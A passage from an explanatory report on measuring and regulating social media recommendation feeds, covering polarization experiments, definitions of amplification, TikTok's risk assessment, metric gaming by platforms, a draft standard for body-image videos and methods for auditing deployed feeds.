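None of these experiments studied teenagers or TikTok, which are central to the European Commission's cases. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a ranking lowered the well-being of 1 user in 100 by 0.5 SD and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.005 SD. By the rule of thumb, researchers would need 640,000 people in each group to detect that. If they recruited only people from the vulnerable 1%, they would need 64 in each group. They could do this ethically by giving half the participants a ranking designed to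 be safer than the usual one. For harms such as worsening eating disorders, a small trial like this would be far more informative than another large study of the general public.

### How the effects compare

Most of the field experiments' numbers for feelings about the parties in the table are not directly comparable. For example, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team compares its 1.5-degree change in the gap between feelings for the two parties with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1-degree change in feelings for the other party alone.

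| Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological | 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect on political attitudes |
| Facebook: fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect on political attitudes |
| X: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | Views 0.12 SD more conservative |
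| X: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect on views |
| X: fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | Less anger and sadness, but only while scrolling |
| X: more hostile posts | 1 week | Other party 2.5 degrees colder | More anger and sadness, but only while scrolling |
| Facebook, X and Reddit: five new rankings | Up to 5 months | Polarization index 0.027 SD lower | Well-being and news knowledge unchanged |
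| Bluesky: diversified instead of engagement-based | 8 weeks | No significant effect on animosity | Better judgement of norms |

Researchers often express such effects in years. American affective polarization has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with undoing two and a half years of that increase. The comparison is accurate, but it makes a change of less than 4% in the gap sound dramatic. They also cite a review of other ways to reduce hostility between parties, such as conversations or quizzes, which found an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Most of those are done once and their effects may not last, whereas a platform can apply a ranking to everyone indefinitely.

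Ranking has much larger effects on what people see than on what they think. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, and feelings moved by 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Standards for exposure are easier to enforce than standards for its effects, because a company can count hostile posts far more precisely than it can measure their effect on the public. But the case for limiting exposure depends partly on the belief that it affects people, and the evidence so far supports only modest effects on hostility.

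### Whether a platform-wide change would do more

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, and a platform-wide ranking would also affect what users share and what creators make.

The point about phones is persuasive. Participants' recorded use of the three platforms averaged less than nine minutes a day, while about half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the experiment changed only a small part of what many of them saw. But changing more of what people see might not produce a proportionally larger effect. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, cutting hostile posts by 91% and increasing them by 23% had effects of about the same size.

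The evidence on sharing is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content. On Bluesky, however, neither the engagement-based feed nor the diversified one significantly changed how often people engaged with toxic posts. Only 13.6% of participants did so at all, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. If toxic sharing is this concentrated elsewhere, a ranking that calms the average user will do little to reduce it unless it also affects the most active users.

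Creators respond to ranking, as European parties did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. They might respond to a new ranking by being more constructive, or they might learn to phrase the same attacks in language that a classifier rates as compassionate. Some users might also move to a rival app if the feed became less enjoyable.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate any of these wider effects. It is reasonable to guess that the platform-wide effect would be larger, and that is a good reason for a company to run a trial. But the guess would be a poor basis for fining a company that had not reduced polarization by a set amount.

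### An experiment that would settle it

To measure effects that spread between people, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities. It could give everyone in a randomly chosen half of a group of towns a new ranking on every device for a year, then compare them with the other towns. In some of those other towns, it could also give the new ranking to a few scattered individuals. If people changed much more in the towns where everyone had the new ranking than those individuals did, that would show that the effects spread between people.

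Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so surveying 100 people in one town provides less information than surveying 100 people from all over the country. The usual adjustment is:

people needed = number for a simple experiment × [1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × r]

Here r is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between towns. If r is 0.01 and the researchers survey 100 people in each town, they need about twice as many people as in a simple experiment. They would need about 350 towns in each group to detect an effect of 0.03 SD, but only about 32 to detect a platform-wide effect of 0.1 SD. A fairly modest trial could test the optimistic claim, even if it couldn't measure the smallest effects.

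Assigning the ranking by town would not show how creators who write for a national audience respond. To measure that, the platform could vary the share of each creator's followers who get the new ranking, from perhaps 10% to 90%, and see whether creators with a larger share on it change what they post. The platform would also need a separate group of new users who had never seen the old ranking, because existing users already follow accounts that the old ranking led them to. It would have to keep a public record of every change to the control group's feed, so that nobody had to reconstruct those changes years later.

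The researchers and the company would need to agree beforehand on the smallest effect that matters, for example 0.05 SD for polarization. If the whole confidence interval fell below that threshold, supporters of an outcome standard for polarization would have to give it up or explain why a smaller effect was worth regulating. If the whole interval lay above it, companies could no longer say that their ranking affects polarization too little to matter.

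## Can a value be turned into a number that still means something once it is a target?

A threshold for polarization, or for any other outcome, is only as good as the measurement behind it. If a survey measures the wrong thing, a company can meet the threshold without helping anyone. A measurement can also work well for years and then fail once a fine or a bonus depends on it, because people start trying to improve the number instead of the outcome it represents.

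### What a good measure has to do

A valid measure of a value has to track what people mean by the word. It also has to give similar results when nothing has changed and different results when something has. Well-being is hard to measure on all three counts.

The question "How cheerful have you felt in the past two weeks?" measures part of what people mean by well-being, but someone who is cheerful and has lost touch with every friend would still score well. Researchers can look for such gaps by comparing the answers with other evidence, such as a doctor's diagnosis or the impressions of people who know the respondent well.

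Answers also vary for no good reason, since the same person may feel gloomier on a wet Thursday than on a sunny Monday. A survey's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. The lower it is, the smaller an effect looks:

measured effect (in SD) = true effect (in SD) × √reliability

If a measure's reliability is 0.64, a true effect of 0.1 SD shows up as 0.08 SD. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, researchers then need 2,500 people in each group instead of 1,600.

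A measure can be accurate and steady but too slow to be useful. People's satisfaction with their lives depends on health, work and family as well as on their phones, so it may hardly change after a month with a better feed. Momentary feelings change faster. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts lower in people's feeds, people reported less anger in surveys taken while scrolling, but not when asked about the whole week. A standard based on the weekly answers would therefore have missed the improvement.

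One way round this is to ask people about a platform instead of about their lives. The University of Southern California's Neely Center runs a survey of this kind, and the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) describes a nationally representative panel of 1,965 people. For each service they use, panel members say whether in the past 28 days they:

- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively
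- saw content they considered bad for the world
- felt a meaningful connection with others
- learned something useful or important

The survey's results are plausible and stable, which suggests that its questions measure something real and do so consistently. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that people most often felt connected on WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messages, and most often learned something on YouTube and Reddit. X had the highest share of users who saw content they thought was bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. The order of the services changed little between the first wave of the survey, in spring 2023, and the sixth, which ended in January 2025.

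The index is less good at detecting change. It clearly registered a rise of 19.6 points in the share of Reddit users who had learned something, but on the same question, rises of 3.7 points for Instagram and 7.9 for Nextdoor were within their margins of error of 4.0 and 8.1. Ranking usually has smaller effects than these. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which asked people much the same four questions, found a decline of 0.038 standard deviations in user experience. On a yes-or-no question that a quarter of people answer "yes", that is less than 2 points. The index can therefore compare platforms and detect large shifts, but it would miss the effects of most changes to a feed.

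Even a clear change in scores can be hard to interpret. If a platform's unhappiest users leave, its scores improve even if it doesn't change how it ranks content, and X lost more than a quarter of its American monthly users over the period. News can also affect scores. Motyl suggests that the 2024 election may help to explain a rise of 9.1 points in the share of X users who learned something.

Yes-or-no survey questions also hide how often something happens. If someone sees 500 posts a month, 1% of them hateful, and notices every hateful one, the chance of seeing at least one that month is over 99%. If the platform removes half of the hateful posts, the chance is still about 92%, so the survey would show only a slight improvement.

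### Amplified compared with what?

Counting what a feed contains avoids some of these problems, and many proposals for regulating feeds do this by referring to "amplification". *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) separates three common meanings of the word: more exposure than under some other algorithm, distribution of any kind, and exposure that users did not choose. Their earlier paper, *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), warned that the word was too unclear for the laws that were starting to use it. *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (EU DisinfoLab, 2025) still found the concept poorly defined and inconsistently documented.

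The comparison with another algorithm is the easiest meaning to measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* uses it too, describing amplification as extra reach relative to a "neutral baseline". As a formula:

amplification = share of the feed under the platform's ranking ÷ share under the baseline

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. In this invented example, 6% of the videos in a 15-year-old girl's feed are about dieting or body shape, and the rule is that amplification must not exceed 1.

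| Baseline (all figures invented) | Body-image videos under the baseline | Amplification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest videos from accounts she follows | 8% | 0.75 | Pass |
| Most-watched videos in her country | 4% | 1.5 | Fail |
| Random sample of all eligible videos | 2% | 3 | Fail |

The same feed passes against the first baseline and fails against the other two, and none of the three baselines is neutral. She may follow fitness accounts because the platform recommended them, just as people on X followed more conservative activists after switching the algorithm on. A company held to that baseline could improve its score by persuading her to follow more fitness accounts. The most-watched list depends on what the ranking promoted earlier. A random sample includes videos in languages she can't read, and almost any personalised feed would fail against it, because a girl who loves horses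 will see far more horses in her feed than a random sample would contain.

Each baseline suits a different question. Comparing a user's feed with posts from the accounts she follows shows what the ranking adds to her own choices, if they really were her own. Comparing it with a list of popular posts shows what personalisation adds. If a legislator writes "amplification" into a law without naming a baseline, the company, or later a judge, has to decide which of these questions matters.

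A ratio also doesn't show the amount. A feed with 0.2% body-image videos against a baseline of 0.05% has an amplification of 4, although most users would rarely see one. A feed with 40% against a baseline of 50% has an amplification of 0.8 and passes. An average over many users also doesn't show how the videos are distributed among them, which matters to anyone worried about rabbit holes. An overall figure of 6% could mean that everybody sees 3 such videos in every 50, or that one user in ten sees 30 in every 50 and the rest see none.

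### What TikTok counted

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act contains many figures, but none that would settle whether its feed repeats sensitive videos too often, a problem the company calls "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. The Commission's case about rabbit holes, which TikTok rejects, concerns the same kind of repetition.

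TikTok's main remedy is "dispersion", meaning its recommender system avoids showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists some of these themes, including mental health and borderline extreme dieting and fitness. Dispersion is a sensible aim, but TikTok does not state how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". A feed could therefore count as dispersed whether 3 or 15 of every 50 videos were about dieting.

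TikTok cites removals as evidence that the remaining risk is "Medium". Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after user reports. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that break no rule. The number of removals therefore does not show whether a teenager still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

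Removal counts are ambiguous even for the content they cover, because a high count may mean that moderators are working hard or that there is a lot to remove. Meta's assessment has the same weakness. Chapman and Steinberg cite its report that Facebook removed 6.8 million items under its policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025, and found 98.9% of them before anyone complained. That percentage covers only what Facebook removed, so it would be the same even if Facebook had missed as many items as it caught.

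TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU were filtering out hashtags or keywords in March 2025. That figure measures how many people use the filters, but what matters is whether the filters work. Someone who filters "diet" may stop seeing dieting videos, or may get the same videos under other words. To find out, TikTok could measure how the number of dieting videos people see changes after they set the filter, and compare that with the change over the same period for similar users without one.

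The risk ratings are too coarse to fill the gap. TikTok gives a single set of ratings to all its "Online Engagement Risks", which include repetition, extended use and social comparison. Readers can't tell from an overall "Medium" how much of the risk comes from repetition.

Documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok has measured some of its tools far more closely than this. Chapman and Steinberg describe internal figures for the year to January 2025 in which 77 to 91% of users had reminders of a daily time limit, a default since 2023, while about 1.5% used screen-time breaks. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than 5 seconds of videos suggesting a break. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the heaviest-using tenth spent more than four hours a day on the app. In tests, the screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, which shows that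 a tool can have very high adoption and a modest effect.

TikTok's managers had also set a numerical limit, but it applied to how much the tools could reduce usage. They would accept a drop of up to 5% in the time that groups such as minors and excessive users spent on the app. The company could therefore set a precise tolerance when its revenue was at stake.

The plaintiffs' side chose most of these documents, many of them concern American users, and some are older than TikTok's current tools. Chapman and Steinberg add that the lawsuits have so far revealed little about the risks of the recommender system itself. TikTok may have good internal data on repetition or may never have collected any.

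### Goodhart's law

Even with better data, a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, when Facebook gave posts points for "meaningful" interactions such as comments, publishers and political parties learned to write posts that drew comments by making people angry.

Turning a measurement into a target can make it misleading even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its ranking, and harmful posts make up exactly 10% of the feed under every one. Each measurement has a random error of about 1 percentage point. The version with the lowest score will typically come out at around 8%, and the company will launch it believing that it has cut harmful posts by a fifth. The company can easily avoid this error by measuring the winning version again on a new sample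 and reporting only the second result.

Deliberate gaming is harder to stop. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one form of it mathematically. In its model, a regulator uses a classifier to score every recommended post from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The platform passes the audit if the average score of the posts it recommends is no higher than a published limit, called the budget.

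But the platform often has several versions of a post to choose from. It can change the caption or thumbnail, use a different automatic summary, or pick one of several near-identical posts. Readers get the same message, but a classifier may give one version a much lower score because of particular words. In Burnat and Davidson's main example, the platform has four harmless posts and three harmful ones, each of which comes in two versions.

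| Post | Score of the original | Score of the altered version | Score of both after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful post 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Harmful post 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful post 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Four harmless posts | 0.05 to 0.14 | none | unchanged |

With a budget of 0.20, the platform can fill the feed with altered harmful posts and still pass, because none of them scores above 0.15. It would want to do this because the altered versions are also the most profitable in the example. Someone comparing this feed with one made up of the original posts would see the average score fall from about 0.9 to about 0.12 and might think the company had made progress.

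The repair is to group all versions of a post and give each the highest score that any of them gets. The platform then gains nothing by swapping versions. Burnat and Davidson also prove that this rule raises scores as little as possible, if every version in a group must have the same score and no version's score may fall.

The repair makes it possible to work out how bad a feed that passes could be. After it, every harmful post scores at least 0.85. If H is the harmful share of the feed, harmful posts alone contribute at least 0.85 × H to the average, and the average can't exceed 0.20. So:

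H ≤ 0.20 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.235

At most about 23.5% of the feed can be harmful. Without the repair, the lowest score of a harmful version is 0.10, and the same reasoning gives H ≤ 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of the feed. That limit is uninformative because the harmful share can never exceed 100%.

The ceiling is a worst case. Burnat and Davidson calculated the most profitable feed that would pass, and found that the repair reduced its share of harmful posts from 100% to 7.4% and the platform's gain from it by 18%. Giving each version its group's average score instead of the highest also stops the swapping, but it is more lenient, raising the ceiling to 42.1% and the harmful share of the most profitable feed to 14.6%.

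The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the regulator publishes the groups in advance and that every version in a group is equally harmful. The second is hard to meet when small changes add up. A dieting video may be nearly the same as a second video, which is nearly the same as a third about recovering from an eating disorder. If all three end up in one group, the recovery story gets the dieting video's score.

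The classifier must also recognise at least one version of every harmful post. If the highest score in some harmful group is only 0.05, the ceiling becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, or 400%, which is again meaningless. Mistakes in the labels raise the ceiling too. If mislabelled posts could make up as much as 10% of the feed, the ceiling rises from 23.5% to 33.5%. An average error rate doesn't establish that 10% limit, because a platform can show mislabelled posts more often than other posts.

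Burnat and Davidson leave out other ways to cheat, such as inventing new kinds of alteration, attacking the classifier or lobbying over the groups. Their tests are also synthetic. They repeated the calculation on 500 randomly generated sets of posts, and the most profitable feed was on average 11.6% harmful with the repair and entirely harmful without it. In another test they used real example sentences from HateCheck, a public collection for testing hate-speech detectors, but the scores were still invented. They prove that a platform can fool a simple audit in this way, but provide no evidence that any platform does so or that the repair would work at the scale of TikTok.

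### A draft standard for repeated body-image videos

A standard that avoided the gaps in TikTok's assessment might look like the one below. The figures are illustrative, and each would need consultation and a trial.

| Entry | Draft | Technical or value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Population | EU accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds, by declared or estimated age, that receive at least 50 recommended videos in 28 days | Value judgement: whom to protect. Technical: how to estimate age |
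| Content | Videos that promote weight loss or an ideal body. Medical advice and recovery stories do not count | Value judgement |
| Metric | Share of these accounts that receive 10 or more such videos in any 50 consecutive recommendations during the 28 days | Technical, apart from the choice of 10 |
| Baseline | The same share among randomly chosen minors whose feed uses no profiling | Value judgement: what to compare with. Technical: random assignment |
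| Threshold | No more than 1% of accounts, and no more than 0.5 percentage points above the baseline | Value judgement |
| Error margin | A 95% interval that allows for sampling and labelling errors. The company passes only if the whole interval is within both limits | Technical: the width. Value judgement: who gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Review date | 1 December 2027. The standard lapses unless the regulator renews it | Value judgement |

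The metric counts concentrated exposure because an average would hide it. If 2% of all videos were about body image and a feed picked videos at random, fewer than one in ten million runs of 50 videos would contain 10 or more of them. Such a run is therefore a sign of some cause other than chance. The cause may be the ranking or the accounts a teenager follows, which is one reason to have a baseline group. The limit of 1% applies whatever the cause, so a platform full of dieting videos can't pass just because its baseline is equally bad.

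The choice of 10 rather than 6 or 15 depends partly on evidence. Researchers could randomly assign vulnerable teenagers to the usual feed or to one with less repetition, and measure how much the repetition affects their symptoms. But no trial can determine how many children a platform should be allowed to expose to such a run. On a service with 5 million minors, a threshold of 1% would allow 50,000 of them to receive one every month.

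The tolerated level of defects varies widely between industries. *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combined 151 audits of YouTube, TikTok and other services and classed about 8 to 10% of recommendations as potentially harmful. Hilbert and colleagues estimate that American authorities accept defects such as mould or insects in around 7% of food samples, and salmonella in 7.5% of samples of chicken and minced beef. Only about 0.1% of consumer goods are faulty enough for a recall. They call these comparisons rough, and researchers probably aim their audits at topics where they expect trouble, so an ordinary feed may be less harmful than the audits' average. Officials arrived at the 7% by judgement, weighing the cost of cleaner food against the harm of dirtier food, and a regulator of feeds would have to do something similar.

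How the rule treats the error margin is a value judgement. If a company samples 20,000 accounts and finds that 0.9% exceed the limit, sampling error alone gives an interval from about 0.77% to 1.03%. The company fails under the draft rule because the interval extends above 1%, even though its best estimate is below 1%. If it sampled 100,000 accounts and still found 0.9%, the interval would narrow to between 0.84% and 0.96% and it would pass, so the rule gives companies a reason to measure carefully. A regulator who wanted to impose a fine might reasonably do the opposite and act only if the whole interval was above 1%.

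Labelling errors could matter more than sampling errors. If a classifier recognises 80% of body-image videos and its mistakes are independent, it will flag every video in a run of exactly 10 only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Most such runs would go uncounted, and the company would appear to pass. People could check every stretch of 10 videos in which the classifier flags at least 7, which would catch 88% of these runs. The published margin of error should include the remaining errors, separately for each language, since a classifier may work much better in English than in Estonian.

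The draft already blocks some forms of gaming. It covers any 50 consecutive recommendations, so a company can't hide a run by splitting it between two 50-video reporting periods. Including estimated ages removes the incentive to leave teenagers registered as adults. Burnat and Davidson's fix would deal with re-uploads and altered captions, though deciding which dieting videos are equivalent would take a lot of human work.

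Other loopholes remain. A feed could show 9 dieting videos in every 50 for a whole month and still pass. A company might meet the limit by cutting everything about bodies, including the recovery stories that some teenagers rely on, or by replacing dieting videos with equally harmful ones about loneliness. The regulator could require the company to publish how many accounts receive 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 dieting videos in a run, and how often recovery stories appear. It could also survey a random sample of minors each year about outcomes such as body dissatisfaction, and keep the exact questions secret until afterwards so that nobody could tune the feed to them. If the number of long runs fell but body dissatisfaction did not, the review in December 2027 would have to consider whether companies had gamed the metric or repetition had mattered less than the regulator believed.

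## Can outsiders tell whether a deployed system meets a standard?

Suppose the draft standard for body-image videos became law, and TikTok reported that only 0.4% of its teenage users in the EU had received a long run of them. An inspector could not check that figure by examining one feed, and only TikTok can see all the feeds at once. By contrast, an inspector who tests one car can expect others of the same model to brake in much the same way. Two teenagers with the same app see different videos, and each feed changes as its owner watches, as creators post and as engineers alter the ranking. In 2023 Elon Musk, then chief executive of X, said that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026).

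An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets stated criteria. The evidence for one can come from six main sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to chosen behaviour, such as watching dieting videos | How many real people get the same result |
| Data donated by users | What particular people received | What other people received, or anything missing from the files |
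| Browser extensions | What appears on a volunteer's screen, and how the volunteer reacts to a changed feed | What happens in phone apps, or which posts the platform considered but didn't send |
| Code inspection | Which rules and signals exist | How strongly each one acts, if the company withholds its settings |
| Legal data access | What the company's records contain, potentially for every user | Whether the records are complete, or how the feed affected people |
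| The company's own experiments and holdout groups | What a ranking does to large numbers of real users | Whether the company ran and reported the tests fairly |

### Watching from the user's side

Researchers can program test accounts to behave like users and record what the feed shows them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) sketch such an audit for the rule against using profiling to target advertisements at minors. Auditors would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 in one and 18 to 25 in the other. Each account would watch videos on a topic such as gaming for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors unless the minors' accounts got significantly fewer advertisements about their topic than the adults' accounts did.

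That last step needs changing. A small test may miss a real difference or find it not significant, so an innocent platform could fail. A very large test could detect a tiny difference and clear a platform that profiles minors almost as much as adults. It would be better to compare the minors' accounts with accounts that have no viewing history, and to decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate.

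Test accounts are good at showing that something can happen, but poor at showing how often it does. If a test account lingers on two dieting videos and gets ten more within the hour, the company can't say that its feed never does this. If auditors followed 300 randomly chosen teenagers and none received a long run of body-image videos, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of teenagers receive one. The same result from 300 scripted accounts would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many teenagers behave like the script.

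Under EU privacy law, real users can request the data a company holds about them and give it to researchers. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, reports that TikTok's files list links and times but leave out the videos, so the content is lost once a link expires. Volunteers may also differ from other users. For example, a teenager with an eating disorder may be especially reluctant to hand over a viewing history.

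Volunteers are still well placed to test whether a feature works for them. *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations* (Gahntz, 2023) cites a crowdsourced Mozilla Foundation study in which people who used YouTube's controls often kept getting the videos they had tried to avoid.

Browser extensions can record the feed as it arrives and also change it, as in the experiments on hostile posts and bridging. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that X sends about 35 posts at a time from a much larger pool that an extension can't easily reach, and that an extension can't change the feeds of whole communities together. Rare exposures are also hard to measure. In one study of the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news, so an ordinary sample would include very few of those users.

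Piccardi and colleagues call experiments on the platform itself the gold standard. Companies run these constantly and occasionally publish one. For example, Bekavac and Mayer note that Twitter's own researchers found its algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Outsiders seldom know which other experiments a company ran, or whether it treated the comparison (holdout) group fairly, so *Better Feeds* proposes that an independent auditor check these groups.

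### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to be independently audited every year. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Solarova and colleagues examined four of the first reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok.

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors using it inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties, and repeat a procedure themselves. These methods suit a system for approving invoices, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check on one afternoon is weak evidence of how it will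 behave the following month.

The Act requires platforms that offer several versions of their recommender system to let users choose between them at any time. The auditors tested this in three different ways:

- **YouTube:** EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options. It concluded that the user's choice had an influence, but gave no measure of its size.
- **Facebook and Instagram:** EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. Its two reports were nearly identical, although the services differ.
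- **TikTok:** KPMG tried to establish whether the options had worked throughout the audit period. It wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems.

TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others passed, but the difference may reflect how thoroughly the auditors tested the controls more than how well the controls worked. For example, a "not interested" button that had no effect could still pass a test of whether people can find it.

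Age checks had a similar problem. The rule on advertising to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta, EY took this to mean the age the user had stated. For YouTube, EY wrote that the company's system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but EY published no error rate. If auditors relied on stated age when checking the draft body-image standard, they might not count a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 as a minor.

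Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also develop automated audits, so they are recommending their own field's methods. They don't propose abolishing the existing audits, which can examine a company's security and management in ways that test accounts can't.

Auditors sometimes rate the companies that pay them as non-compliant. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected that argument. Scott and Jahangir add that the risk assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe online.

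### What X's published code reveals

Reading the code seems more direct, but researchers rarely can. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. In November 2026 they published an audit of the code that X had voluntarily released in 2023 and updated in September 2025.

The release has about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back towards its source, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They checked every claim against the code themselves. They set aside code that the 2025 feed never reaches and sorted the rest into four levels.

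| Level | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts more than 48 hours old are ineligible for ranking |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | A multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, 0.75 by default |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service, and the form of the answer | A label from X's language model, Grok, that marks a post as spam |
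| Opaque | A name | The internal list of "evergreen" posts |

Tracing the code led to 13 places where it depends on something that X did not publish. The most important gaps concern the score. The ranking model is missing, and all 30 weights for combining its predictions have a default value of 0. If X used those defaults, every post would get the same score, so the real values must come from elsewhere. An auditor with code like this could see that comments have a weight, but not whether that weight is 5, which put the puppy first in the earlier example, or 15, which put the quarrel first.

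Outsiders also can't tell from the code how Grok labels posts. When X turns this part of the system on, Grok attaches 13 labels to each post, including whether it is violent or low-quality, and the code shows where some of these labels can remove a post. One label gives a post's political inclination. According to a note in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. However, the system can also log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each viewer received, and outsiders can't tell whether X uses this option or what happens to the logs.

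Outsiders also can't tell from the code whether paying X buys a larger audience. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts by subscribers with blue checkmarks by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 version, but checkmark status still goes into the unpublished ranking model, which could use it to raise a post's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. An auditor who didn't check which code was still in use might have accused X of applying the old boosts.

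These findings concern the released code, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs it. X separately published a rewritten recommender system in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Their audit is most useful for identifying what to ask for next: the real weights, Grok's instructions and error rates, and a record of which components are running. An auditor would also need the labels X had stored, because rerunning Grok with the same instructions might produce a different label for the same post.

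### Why tests from outside can mislead

In a black-box audit, the auditor supplies inputs and observes the outputs without seeing how the system works. Even if all the outputs are genuine, the auditor can reach a wrong conclusion if the inputs represent the wrong people.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a model trained on Californian data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Among Californians, the shares of men and women it classed as high earners differed by 0.01. When the same model was tested on people from another state, estimates of this gap were off by about 0.13 on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the gap exceeded 0.2, a common limit. Similarly, if auditors give too many test accounts an interest in fitness, they will overestimate how many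 body-image videos teenagers see.

Their remedy is for the platform to give the auditor data about its real users, altered to protect privacy. One way is to change some answers at random. Suppose 10% of teenagers received a long run of body-image videos, and the platform keeps each yes-or-no record with a probability of 0.73 and reverses it otherwise. The share of "yes" records becomes:

0.10 × 0.73 + 0.90 × 0.27 = 0.316

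The auditor knows the probabilities and can calculate the true figure, (0.316 − 0.27) ÷ (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.10, without knowing whether any one teenager's record is true. However, the privacy protection makes the estimate less precise. The researchers ran many of their tests at a much weaker privacy setting, under which a yes-or-no record would stay the same more than 99.99% of the time. Their estimates became less accurate as they strengthened the setting. The method also assumes that the platform starts with honest data.

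Small choices in an audit's set-up can also affect its findings. Stravato Emes notes that researchers can reach materially different conclusions if they change an account's settings, the length of its sessions or the videos it first watches. Solarova and colleagues propose fixing the measurements in advance and running automated accounts for weeks or months. That makes audits easier to compare, but it assumes that the accounts behave like people, and Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current ones generally don't. Auditors could also vary the set-up deliberately and publish the whole range of results.

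Information from the platform is not always reliable either. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

More seriously, a company may recognise the auditor and behave better, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues analyse this for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to remove a post. A dishonest company changes just enough of its answers to the auditor to appear to treat two groups equally, while giving its users the original decisions. If the company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and honest.

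The researchers therefore suggest that auditors secretly collect their own examples with known correct answers. Suppose a company's alterations raise its moderation model's error rate on these examples to 18%. The auditor will notice if honest models all get about 10% wrong, but not if their error rates range from 10% to 20%.

In the researchers' simulations, more examples solved the problem in only one of four cases, the easy task of detecting whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. In the other three, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 examples. The remedy also assumes that correct answers exist, which is reasonable for a user's age but not for the order of videos in a feed.

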